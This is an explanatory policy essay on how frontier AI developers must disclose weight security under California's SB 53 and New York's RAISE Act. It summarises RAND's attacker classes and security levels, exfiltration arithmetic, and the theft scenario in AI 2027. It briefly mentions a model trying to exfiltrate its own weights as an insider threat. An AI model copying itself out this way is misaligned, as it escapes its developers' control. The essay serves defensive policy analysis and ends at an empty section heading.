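# Disclosure of model weight security practices under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

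## Model weights and RAND's five security levels

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish, among other things, how they secure the weights of models they have not released. RAND, an American research organization, has proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer can stop from stealing its weights. The question is whether readers can learn something comparable to a RAND level from the descriptions the two laws require.

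### What a thief gains from a copy

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A trained model is essentially a very large file of these numbers, plus a much smaller amount of code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers who do not want to give the file away keep it on servers and sell access to the model. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), users of these models send inputs and get outputs through a website or a programming interface, without direct access to the weights. The developer can therefore refuse some requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the file can avoid these controls by running the model privately, and can remove most of its safeguards with some further training.

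Stealing a model's weights is also far cheaper than training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Rebuilding the weights from scratch requires the original developer's computing power, training data and accumulated methods, whereas a thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the fixed structure that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the file. Those prices are more than two years old, but a copy is worth nearly as much as the original because running a model costs so much less than making one.

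The developer also cannot take back a copy once it has leaked. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore, et al., 2026), compares stolen model weights with stolen research methods. Weights give a thief an immediate capability without any research, but not the capacity to build successive generations of models. That capacity comes from the research methods, which are slower to yield results but in some respects more valuable.

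Weights are nevertheless easier to guard than ideas, which is half of RAND's reason for concentrating on them. The file for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its day) takes up terabytes. Exfiltrating a file that large, or copying it out of a system without permission, takes time and leaves traces that a security team can look for. Few people need to read the whole file, because most uses only require a program to run the model and return the result. A developer can therefore put a restrictive interface between its own staff and the weights. Ideas are harder to contain because an engineer can remember a model's architecture, and many engineers have to know it. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone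 call or a conversation at a party.

### How RAND built the scale

Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote the 2024 report from published sources and interviews with 32 experts (the concluding chapter gives the number as 31). Six were national-security officials, six came from the information-security industry, fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialized in threats from insiders, meaning people with authorized access to a developer's systems.

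*Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes, then lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. It includes a technique if RAND found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that are not public.

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorized code, obtaining credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as using a model's answers to train an imitation of it. The other four go beyond ordinary hacking: eavesdropping and getting into networks that have no outside connection; physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover; tampering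 with suppliers; and bribing, extorting or planting staff. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another, since each can be a separate path to the weights.

RAND then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each technique is for each class of attacker, assuming the victim is an average technology company with only basic protections. The scores are roughly the middle of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. A control is a single security measure, such as encryption or approval by two people. RAND placed each control in the lowest security level whose matching attacker could feasibly use the technique the control blocks, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. RAND rated eight techniques infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that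 plans only against criminals has no particular reason to have defended against them.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class has a title but is defined by the resources in its description, which take precedence where the two seem to differ. An attacker in a higher class can do everything that one in a lower class can. RAND then defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, in terms of the matching class.

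| Class | Team and duration | Budget for the operation | Matching level: a system that… |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
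| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4, standard operations of leading institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
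| OC5, top-priority operations of the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by such institutions |

The classes differ in more than money and staff. The OC3 syndicate has major attack infrastructure but no existing access to its target. The two state classes can operate with legal cover and intercept communications. An OC5 operation also uses access that a state has built up over decades.

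OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal hacking groups. They have little in common, but RAND grouped them because a robust defense against either costs about the same, even though the necessary controls only partly overlap. SL3 requires defenses against both, so a developer that defends against only one has not reached it.

The word "state" covers two of RAND's attacker classes, OC4 and OC5, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations are reserved for the few targets those countries care about most. A developer that says only that it defends against states could mean either class, and the weights of a model with military or strategic value could plausibly be among those few targets.

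RAND defines the first four levels as systems that "can likely" stop the attacker, but defines SL5 only as a system that could plausibly be claimed to do so.

### The benchmark for each level

RAND also describes a benchmark for each level, an example system with the controls it estimates are the minimum for that level. The benchmarks are cumulative too.

At SL1, a developer has the security controls of a reasonably careful office. It encrypts the weights, limits and logs access to them, requires two-factor authentication, and installs software updates within about two weeks. Its security team may be a single person.

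The SL2 benchmark consists mostly of applying standard security practices everywhere. The developer keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and uses stronger encryption, with the keys in a dedicated management system. Staff identify themselves with physical security keys. The developer also tracks copies of the weights across its network, keeps logs that nobody can edit, has an accredited outside firm try to break in before it considers the system secure, and keeps qualified responders on call around the clock. The threat model at this level excludes insiders, whom RAND names as one of the biggest remaining risks.

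SL3 restricts even authorized staff's access to the weights. They must work through interfaces that make copying hard, under a cap on how much data can come out, or on an isolated network. RAND suggests limits of 100 people with capped access, 50 with direct access on the isolated network and 20 who can make copies. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and no third-party service has access to the weights. The developer runs background checks, hires an elite outside team to attack the system with employee credentials and a full view of the code, and employs at least two dozen security staff, or 5 percent of its headcount if that is more. It also maintains two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other has failed completely.

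At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software and general-purpose machines at critical points. It keeps the weights in physically separate installations whose cables limit total output per year to a small share of the file's size (RAND's example is 5 percent). It processes the weights with confidential computing, which keeps data inside a protected part of the chip during use. It bans phones and laptops from the area and uses four independent layers of security. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience of state-level attackers, and it can veto product decisions. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet the storage requirements.

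The SL5 benchmark calls for storing weights on a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes can leave in a month by any means, or inside tamperproof devices that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. Nobody had built such devices when RAND wrote its report. The benchmark also requires armed guards at the site, bars anyone from working alone with the system, and makes data unrecoverable if its key is lost. Protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive compartmented intelligence, and the number of independent security layers rises to eight.

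### Why a list of controls does not prove a level

A system meets one of RAND's security levels if it can probably stop a certain kind of attacker. RAND separately provides benchmarks, which list security measures to install and practices to follow, and writes that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Irregular, a security company headed by the report's co-author Dan Lahav, likewise describes the benchmark systems in its summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, as preliminary ones that "roughly achieve" each level.

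One reason for the caution is that a control's name leaves out most of what makes it work. The SL3 cap on output, for example, would appear on a list of controls as "output limits" regardless of the size of the quota, the number of accounts or whether total output is also capped. RAND suggests that a researcher might get a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model. However, RAND warns that a compressed version or only part of the file can still be valuable to a thief, and advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. At that size, the researcher would need a little over eight years, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months, unless a separate cap on total output, which RAND also suggests, stopped the transfer.

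According to RAND, confidential computing protects model weights only if the hardware resists physical attack, the encryption key never leaves the protected area, and the code inside that area can output only the model's responses. Graphics chips in 2024 did not meet the requirement for physical resistance.

Lists of controls also have unknown gaps. RAND based its controls on attacks it knew about, but assumed that capable states have others. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even when a system has every listed control, an attacker can steal a forgotten copy of the weights from a poorly protected server.

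A missing control does not disprove that a developer has reached a level either, because the developer may get the same protection by other means. RAND more modestly suggests using a benchmark to see whether a developer *consistently* falls short of what experts expect. Testing would support a claim to a level, and the benchmarks include a good deal of it: outside break-in attempts from SL2, attacks with insider credentials from SL3, and deliberate attempts to exfiltrate the weights at SL4. Even then, RAND says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and sometimes controversial.

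The experts largely agreed about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, and whether output caps are a superb defense or a useless nuisance. A claim to meet SL2 therefore has close to a professional consensus behind it, which a claim to meet SL5 would lack.

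The report's scope is also limited. It covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights, but not sabotage or the misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. It mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, and RAND notes that developers have a harder task in countries whose own intelligence services operate against domestic targets. The feasibility scores describe 2024 and measure attackers by their people and money. An attacker with the same resources may achieve more now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources.

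RAND also declines to say which level any model needs. It treats that as a separate decision, which depends on what the model can do and whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere. Others have gone further. The scenario *AI 2027*, for example, adapted the levels for a forecast of theft by a state.

### The top level and government help

RAND's 2024 report states, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." RAND judged that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. It estimated that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, and that a developer would probably need help from the national-security community to implement them all. RAND also listed eight urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully carried out, most of them achievable within about a year. Several, such as hardened interfaces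 and insider-threat programs, belong to the SL3 benchmark, which suggests that the leading companies had not fully met it in mid-2024.

In 2025, Nevo proposed a national effort to secure model weights. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and that a data center that could do both was unlikely without US government support. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argued that companies would not spend enough unprompted, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and because a company that pays for security when its rivals do not will fall behind them.

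Securing sites that only run finished models may be achievable sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design that places such sites behind one-way data links, and argues that they can be built today with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. This does not contradict the earlier conclusion, which concerned models connected to the internet.

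*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-center operators. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026 and was released more widely that May. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes the goal as cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain security that can withstand the most capable states. The group wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029, which agrees with RAND's guess of five years.

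The draft concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A developer would do its training and internal work on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth should prevent exfiltration even after other defenses have failed. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted physical media, which the draft acknowledges could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. The draft also finds that current commercial AI chips fall short of the requirements and that chip makers need years to add the missing features.

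Thiergart and colleagues cover more than RAND did. They want to protect research software, inputs and outputs along with the weights, and to guard against sabotage as well as theft. They also count an AI model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a kind of insider, though this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

The draft is not yet a test that a company could pass. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, an existing US government catalog of controls. Later versions are meant to map in detail the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs. Under the draft's rules on secure buildings, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager acts as the accrediting authority, so no outsider would have to agree that a building qualifies. The draft also leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough. It describes its five-tier vetting scheme as the strongest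 feasible private approximation of government clearances, and says companies may need classified contracts or new legal authority to go further.

### Separate levels for ideas

In July 2026, RAND extended the scale from weights to algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They kept the five classes of attacker, drew on 20 experts, and identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including looking over a researcher's shoulder and drawing out secrets in conversation.

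Weights can be kept in a few guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people, so the main defense for insights is to let each person know only part of them. Strict rules on foreign travel begin at the fourth level, and the fifth adds a ban on remote work and calls for on-site living quarters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now write WSL for the weight levels and ISL for the insight levels, and they note that a developer might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at once. A company that announces only "Security Level 4" has therefore not said whether the level applies to its weights or its insights. The original scale is the relevant one here because the statutory duty in California and New York concerns weights.

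### Do numbered levels measure anything?

A skeptic can object that every scale of this kind confuses written policy with resistance to attack. Documents that define security levels tend to treat security as the enforcement of rules, but a company can enforce its rules perfectly and still lose its weights, because no one can write rules that anticipate everything. Organizations also learn that the assurance they want requires an isolated network, decide that isolation is too inconvenient, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's SL5 benchmark is open to this objection because it requires a completely isolated network but later allows external connections to it for production-critical uses.

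RAND's reply begins with its definitions, which tie each level to a kind of attacker. A company that followed every rule and then lost its weights to a criminal gang would therefore have strong evidence against its claim to SL3. RAND admits that an overly prescriptive scheme can draw attention away from an organization's particular needs, but it argues that the alternative is worse. General frameworks increasingly let each organization set its own requirements, which can lead to wildly different ideas of what counts as secure. That is harder to accept when a theft would harm people outside the company than when the company risks only its own money, and those people then have no common measure for comparing developers.

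The reply seems right about the definitions but weaker about how people will use them. The skeptic's complaint applies to any level that a company states without supporting tests, and tests would settle less at SL5, where the experts could not agree on what would work. The scale is more reliable at SL2 and SL3, where a reader who knew the attacker, the controls and the test results could form a reasonable judgment about a developer's claim.

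### Five questions for a published framework

Each distinction above concerns something a developer can state or omit when it publicly describes its security. A reader can therefore ask five questions about any company's framework.

1. Which attackers does the developer name? A level has no content without one, and a phrase such as "sophisticated actors" could cover anything from a syndicate with $1 million to a state with $1 billion.
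2. Which level does the developer state? It may use RAND's scale or one that a reader can convert to it, and it should be clear that the level applies to weights and to which models.
3. Which controls does the developer list? A useful list gives enough detail for comparison with a benchmark, such as how many people have access or how much data can leave.
4. What evidence does the developer offer? Controls on paper do not show that an attacker would fail, so it matters who tested them, with what access, and what the testers found.
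5. Does the developer describe a present state or a goal? Some of the controls for the upper levels take years to build, and a company that plans to reach SL4 may be at SL2 today.

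## State theft of model weights in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

How much a reader needs from developers' security disclosures depends on who might steal the weights and what the theft would change. Two widely read works describe theft by a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. In both, theft matters most once a model can do AI research, because the thief can then use the model to speed up its own AI research.

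### How China steals Agent-2

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and its executives realize that China could get nearly the same boost by stealing the model's weights. OpenBrain's security is then at RAND's security level 2 (SL2). By mid-2026 the company has raised it to SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states.

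In AI 2027, US export controls have left China short of computing power, with about 12 percent of the world's AI chips by capacity, and DeepCent is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership starts merging the country's AI companies into one national effort, and its intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. The agencies already collect research secrets routinely, but weights are harder to get, and the planners expect only one chance because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong for them to breach.

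In AI 2027, China waits to steal OpenBrain's model weights until the company has developed Agent-2. The model, still in training in January 2027, triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and the company keeps it for internal use. In February OpenBrain presents it to the US government. The president decides against nationalizing the company but adds security requirements to its defense contract. China steals the weights before these requirements can help. The attackers use an insider's access, get past the servers' encryption and copy the file in pieces in under two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but too late to prevent the theft.

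The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. The president also authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

In AI 2027, China steals no later model. By May, US officials are satisfied with the protection of the weights and worry more about research secrets, which an employee can pass on in conversation. The last Chinese spy is caught through wiretaps in August. Some Chinese officials want to try to steal the weights again, perhaps by physically entering a data center, but for now DeepCent has to train its own models. At that point it is two months behind OpenBrain and progressing about half as fast, mainly because it lacks computing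 power.

So the theft narrows the gap but does not close it. RAND's distinction between weights and research methods is also less clear for Agent-2, because the model can do AI research and DeepCent uses it to work on successors.

*AI 2027* treats a theft of this kind as close to the default. Its tabletop exercise opens in April 2027, when China already has the weights. The website's description of the exercise says it is unlikely that any company's security will become good enough to stop China in the near future.

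### Dean's forecast of security levels

Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives the reasoning. Dean splits RAND's scale into levels for weights and levels for research secrets, as RAND did a year later. He also defines the weights levels more exactly than RAND, whose phrase "can likely" has no probability or deadline attached. For example, a company is at weights level 4 if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of RAND's fourth class who tries to steal its frontier weights in under two months.

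The two-month deadline lets a reader check a security level against something measurable, such as how fast data can leave a building. Its drawback is that the state operations RAND describes last a year or more, so a company that holds out for two months could still lose its weights in the third.

Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, and that Google might be at level 3. Dean based the level 2 estimate on an assumption that around 1,000 employees worked with the weights in their daily research, which left the two companies exposed to insiders. The number suggested in RAND's SL3 benchmark is about a tenth of that. Dean relied on the companies' size and habits, and cited no test of their defenses.

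The table shows Dean's forecast for the two fictional companies. The last column is calculated from the file sizes because some of the forecast's monthly transfer rates are too low to move the whole file in two months.

| Date | OpenBrain's weights level | DeepCent's weights level | Size of frontier weights | Average speed needed to copy them in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.5 to 3 megabits a second |
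| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 4 terabytes | 6 megabits a second |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 8 terabytes | 12 megabits a second |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 10 terabytes | 15 megabits a second |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 8 terabytes | 12 megabits a second |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 terabytes | 8 megabits a second |

Dean expected security to improve little in 2025, because companies benefit from giving researchers easy access and the Chinese company DeepSeek was already giving away models close to the frontier. The incentive changes in 2026, when models begin to speed up research noticeably. After the theft, a top-priority government effort raises the American company's security from level 3 to level 5 in about a year. The weight files shrink late in 2027 because better algorithms get more out of smaller models.

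Some of this draws on anonymous polls of security professionals at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, which 27 of the 30 participants answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would successfully implement SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or a strong legal incentive. Fifteen disagreed that a government effort with a budget of more than $100 billion could bring an entire frontier project to SL5 in less than six months.

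A second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants, who gave a 42 percent chance that a data center on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's planned computing project, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised that estimate because AI and government involvement both advance faster in the scenario, so the forecast of SL5 by the end of 2027 is more optimistic than the poll's estimate. The same group gave even odds that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it had selected its staff to avoid this.

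People who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more likely than other security professionals to expect thefts, and 27 answers are too few to give a precise probability. The answers do show that people who didn't write the scenario also expected a theft.

### Why limits on outgoing traffic matter

According to Dean, the main difficulty in reaching level 3 is restricting the fast internet connections that leave a data center. A thief who copied the forecast's largest file, 10 terabytes in April 2027, over 60 days would need an average of only about 15 megabits a second. Many home internet connections are faster. *AI 2027* puts the outgoing capacity of a large data center at around 100 gigabytes a second, so the theft would use roughly one part in 50,000 of it. A security team that watches only for surges could easily miss it.

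The theft in the scenario moves a file of about 3 terabytes in two hours, which takes more than 3 gigabits a second, about 200 times the rate above. Monitoring might catch a transfer on that scale, as it does in the story, but defenders would then have to stop it within minutes.

A low enough cap on total outgoing data works in both cases. RAND's SL5 benchmark sets the limit at 50 gigabytes a month, at which rate copying 10 terabytes would take almost 17 years. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could shrink the file tenfold, but copying it would still take 20 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then. Caps don't stop someone from carrying storage drives out of the building. They are also useless for protecting research secrets, since Dean's definition allows a secure company to lose at most one kilobyte of its most important material.

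### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner had argued for security that could withstand state actors ten months before *AI 2027*, in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter concedes that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the underlying recipe. Aschenbrenner mainly fears that China will steal a model that can automate AI research just before its owner uses it to make very rapid progress. China could run the copy immediately and begin the same process, even from far behind. The United States would then lose its lead and the time it had to make the systems safe. Aschenbrenner argues that there is some room for caution with a lead of one or two years but none with a lead of one or two months.

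Situational Awareness argues that companies must start preparing for state theft well before they have a model worth stealing, because the new hardware and redesigned data centers they need take years to build. Its security requirements resemble RAND's upper levels and include continual break-in tests by the National Security Agency or a similar body. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance to single digits.

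One objection is that these security measures would slow American companies down. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10 percent slowdown may well put one company at a disadvantage to its rivals, but that the country is better off if every company accepts it than if China gets everything. That seems right if the slowdown is about 10 percent, but the figure is only illustrative, and isolating researchers from outside networks could slow companies down much more.

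*Situational Awareness* also contains a less absolute standard, which is that security must stay ahead of the effort China is making at the time. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that China had not yet grasped what was at stake and so was not yet trying its hardest. By this standard, a company that stays at SL3 might be adequately protected one year and badly exposed the next. The standard also implies that levels short of SL5 are worth having, as *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues.

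### Outside estimates of the companies' levels

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at leading AI companies was little better than at a random startup. *Situational Awareness* notes that Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security among them, placed itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. The levels on that scale do not match RAND's.

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 on RAND's scale and moving toward a solid SL3 (Thiergart, *Security*, 2025). A few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart said this was a personal estimate and that nobody had stated the levels publicly.

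The most recent figure comes from a *Financial Times* report in early December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is better evidence than the earlier guesses if the reviewers had access to the companies' systems, but it reached the public second-hand and through unnamed sources.

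The three estimates on RAND's scale are roughly consistent. They suggest a rise from about SL2 to about SL3 in two years, and Dean forecast the same rise for the fictional OpenBrain by December 2026. None of the estimates puts a company solidly at SL4. OpenBrain is also at SL3 when China steals Agent-2.

### What the scenario's authors would have companies disclose

Although a theft of model weights is central to the plot of *AI 2027*, its authors' main transparency proposals do not include having companies publish their security levels.

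In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed four measures in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which first appeared in TIME. Companies would tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability. They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would also publish their safety cases, which are arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Employees who reported serious risks would get legal protection. None of the measures is specifically about weight security. A thorough safety case might discuss theft, and a protected employee might report poor security, but Kokotajlo and Ball mention neither possibility.

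Kokotajlo and colleagues returned to the subject in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, makes securing model weights against theft by states one of its basic conditions. Under the plan, nearly all research would be published, including algorithms and code, but the weights would stay inside the data centers, with outgoing data capped at about 1 megabyte a second.

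That cap allows about 2.6 terabytes out a month, some 50 times RAND's SL5 limit. At that rate, a 10-terabyte file could leave in just under four months and a 5-terabyte file in about two. The plan treats the cap as one layer of defense among others. It would also put everything that leaves into a public record and place government auditors on site. The plan relies on inspection and a physical limit, and does not require companies to publish a security level or describe their defenses.

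The plan also reverses Aschenbrenner's priorities. He considered protecting research secrets more urgent than protecting model weights. The plan describes protecting those secrets to SL5 as incredibly difficult, estimates very roughly that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred arrangement, and accepts that leakage in return for better public scrutiny.

A podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox lists Kokotajlo's shorter-term wishes as chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more expertise in government, and limits on the share of computing power that companies use for research. This list also leaves out disclosure of security practices.

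### Would a theft change much?

A country that is only slightly behind has less to gain from a stolen model, since it will soon have its own equivalent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the 2026 scenario, put the American lead at perhaps eight months and questioned whether it would necessarily grow. Kokotajlo replied that neither side was confident about this. Aschenbrenner's remark about GPT-4 also supports the objection, because he grants that stealing an ordinary model achieves little.

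The objection is weaker for the models in the scenario. Comparisons between countries mostly use released models, and a company's best internal models may be well ahead of those. A lead of a few months also matters more once AI speeds up research. In the scenario, DeepCent is only two months behind in August 2027 and still losing ground. Countries other than China might also steal weights. Russia tries and fails to steal Agent-2 in the scenario, and Aschenbrenner worries about Iran and North Korea, which have further to catch up.

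Thiergart adds that if two countries are evenly matched, each has more reason to sabotage the other's models and data, and the victim may never recover its position. The risk of sabotage is a good reason to spend money on security, but it is less relevant to disclosures about weight theft, because a company could protect its weights from copying and still leave its training data open to tampering.

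A second objection is that a rival can reproduce much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers and proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and avoid detection. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate research technique, but they object to the unauthorized access and the scale. They say the distillation gives the companies much shorter development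 times and lower costs.

If the agencies are right, perfect weight security would not have kept these abilities from spreading. But distillation requires access to the model's outputs. In AI 2027, OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, so DeepCent cannot query it and has to steal the weights. Weight security therefore matters most for unreleased models, which the California and New York laws concern. For a released model, a statement about weight security covers only one of the ways a rival can acquire its abilities.

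### Revised dates and the public record

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved later since April 2025. A note added to the scenario in November 2025 explains that its team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches humans across the board, while their median estimates were somewhat later. An earlier note had pushed the median for fully automated coding back by a year and a half. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The theft in the scenario takes place 22 months after its publication, so that slower pace would put it between spring and late 2027, although the pace of AI progress is a poor guide to when a spy agency will act. In the new scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government intervention.

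As of early December 2026, no state was publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has. RAND's experts said that top-level state attacks mostly stay secret, and Dean's ten respondents gave only a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover a theft within a month. The poll's prediction is also for 2030, which is still several years away.

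### What a worried reader would need to know

A reader who takes the scenario seriously would first want to know whether a company can stop a state from stealing its weights, and whether the company means a routine state operation or a top-priority one. The answer would be much more useful if the company gave a probability and a period, like Dean's 95 percent over two months, and explained how it arrived at them.

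The statement would have to cover the most capable model inside the company, even if the company has no plans to sell it. Because the thieves in the scenario have an insider, the statement would also have to say how many people can reach the weights and whether the defenses would hold if one of them worked for a foreign government. For outgoing data, the useful number is how long it would take to get all the weights out without triggering a response. A company could publish that number without revealing how its network is set up.

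In AI 2027, OpenBrain's new security requirements come too late. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports a similar complaint about Anthropic from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher. He noted that the company's chief executive was predicting human-level AI for 2026, but the company had no plan for reaching the security such AI would require by then. A disclosure would need to state the security level that outside testers found on a certain date, the level the company expects its next models to need, and when it expects to reach that level.

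The press report of December 2026 already contained roughly the information that OpenAI and Anthropic would disclose by admitting to SL3, though not who carried out the reviews or what they tested. This weakens an objection the two companies might raise, that the admission would invite an attack.

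## What California and New York require developers to say about weight security

California and New York use the same 17 words to say what large AI developers must describe about the security of unreleased weights. Neither state requires a developer to name an attacker, state a security level or report a test, but both penalize a developer that breaks its published commitments or misleads the public about them.

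California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires a "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The seventh of the ten subjects the framework must cover is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

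### The wording of the clause

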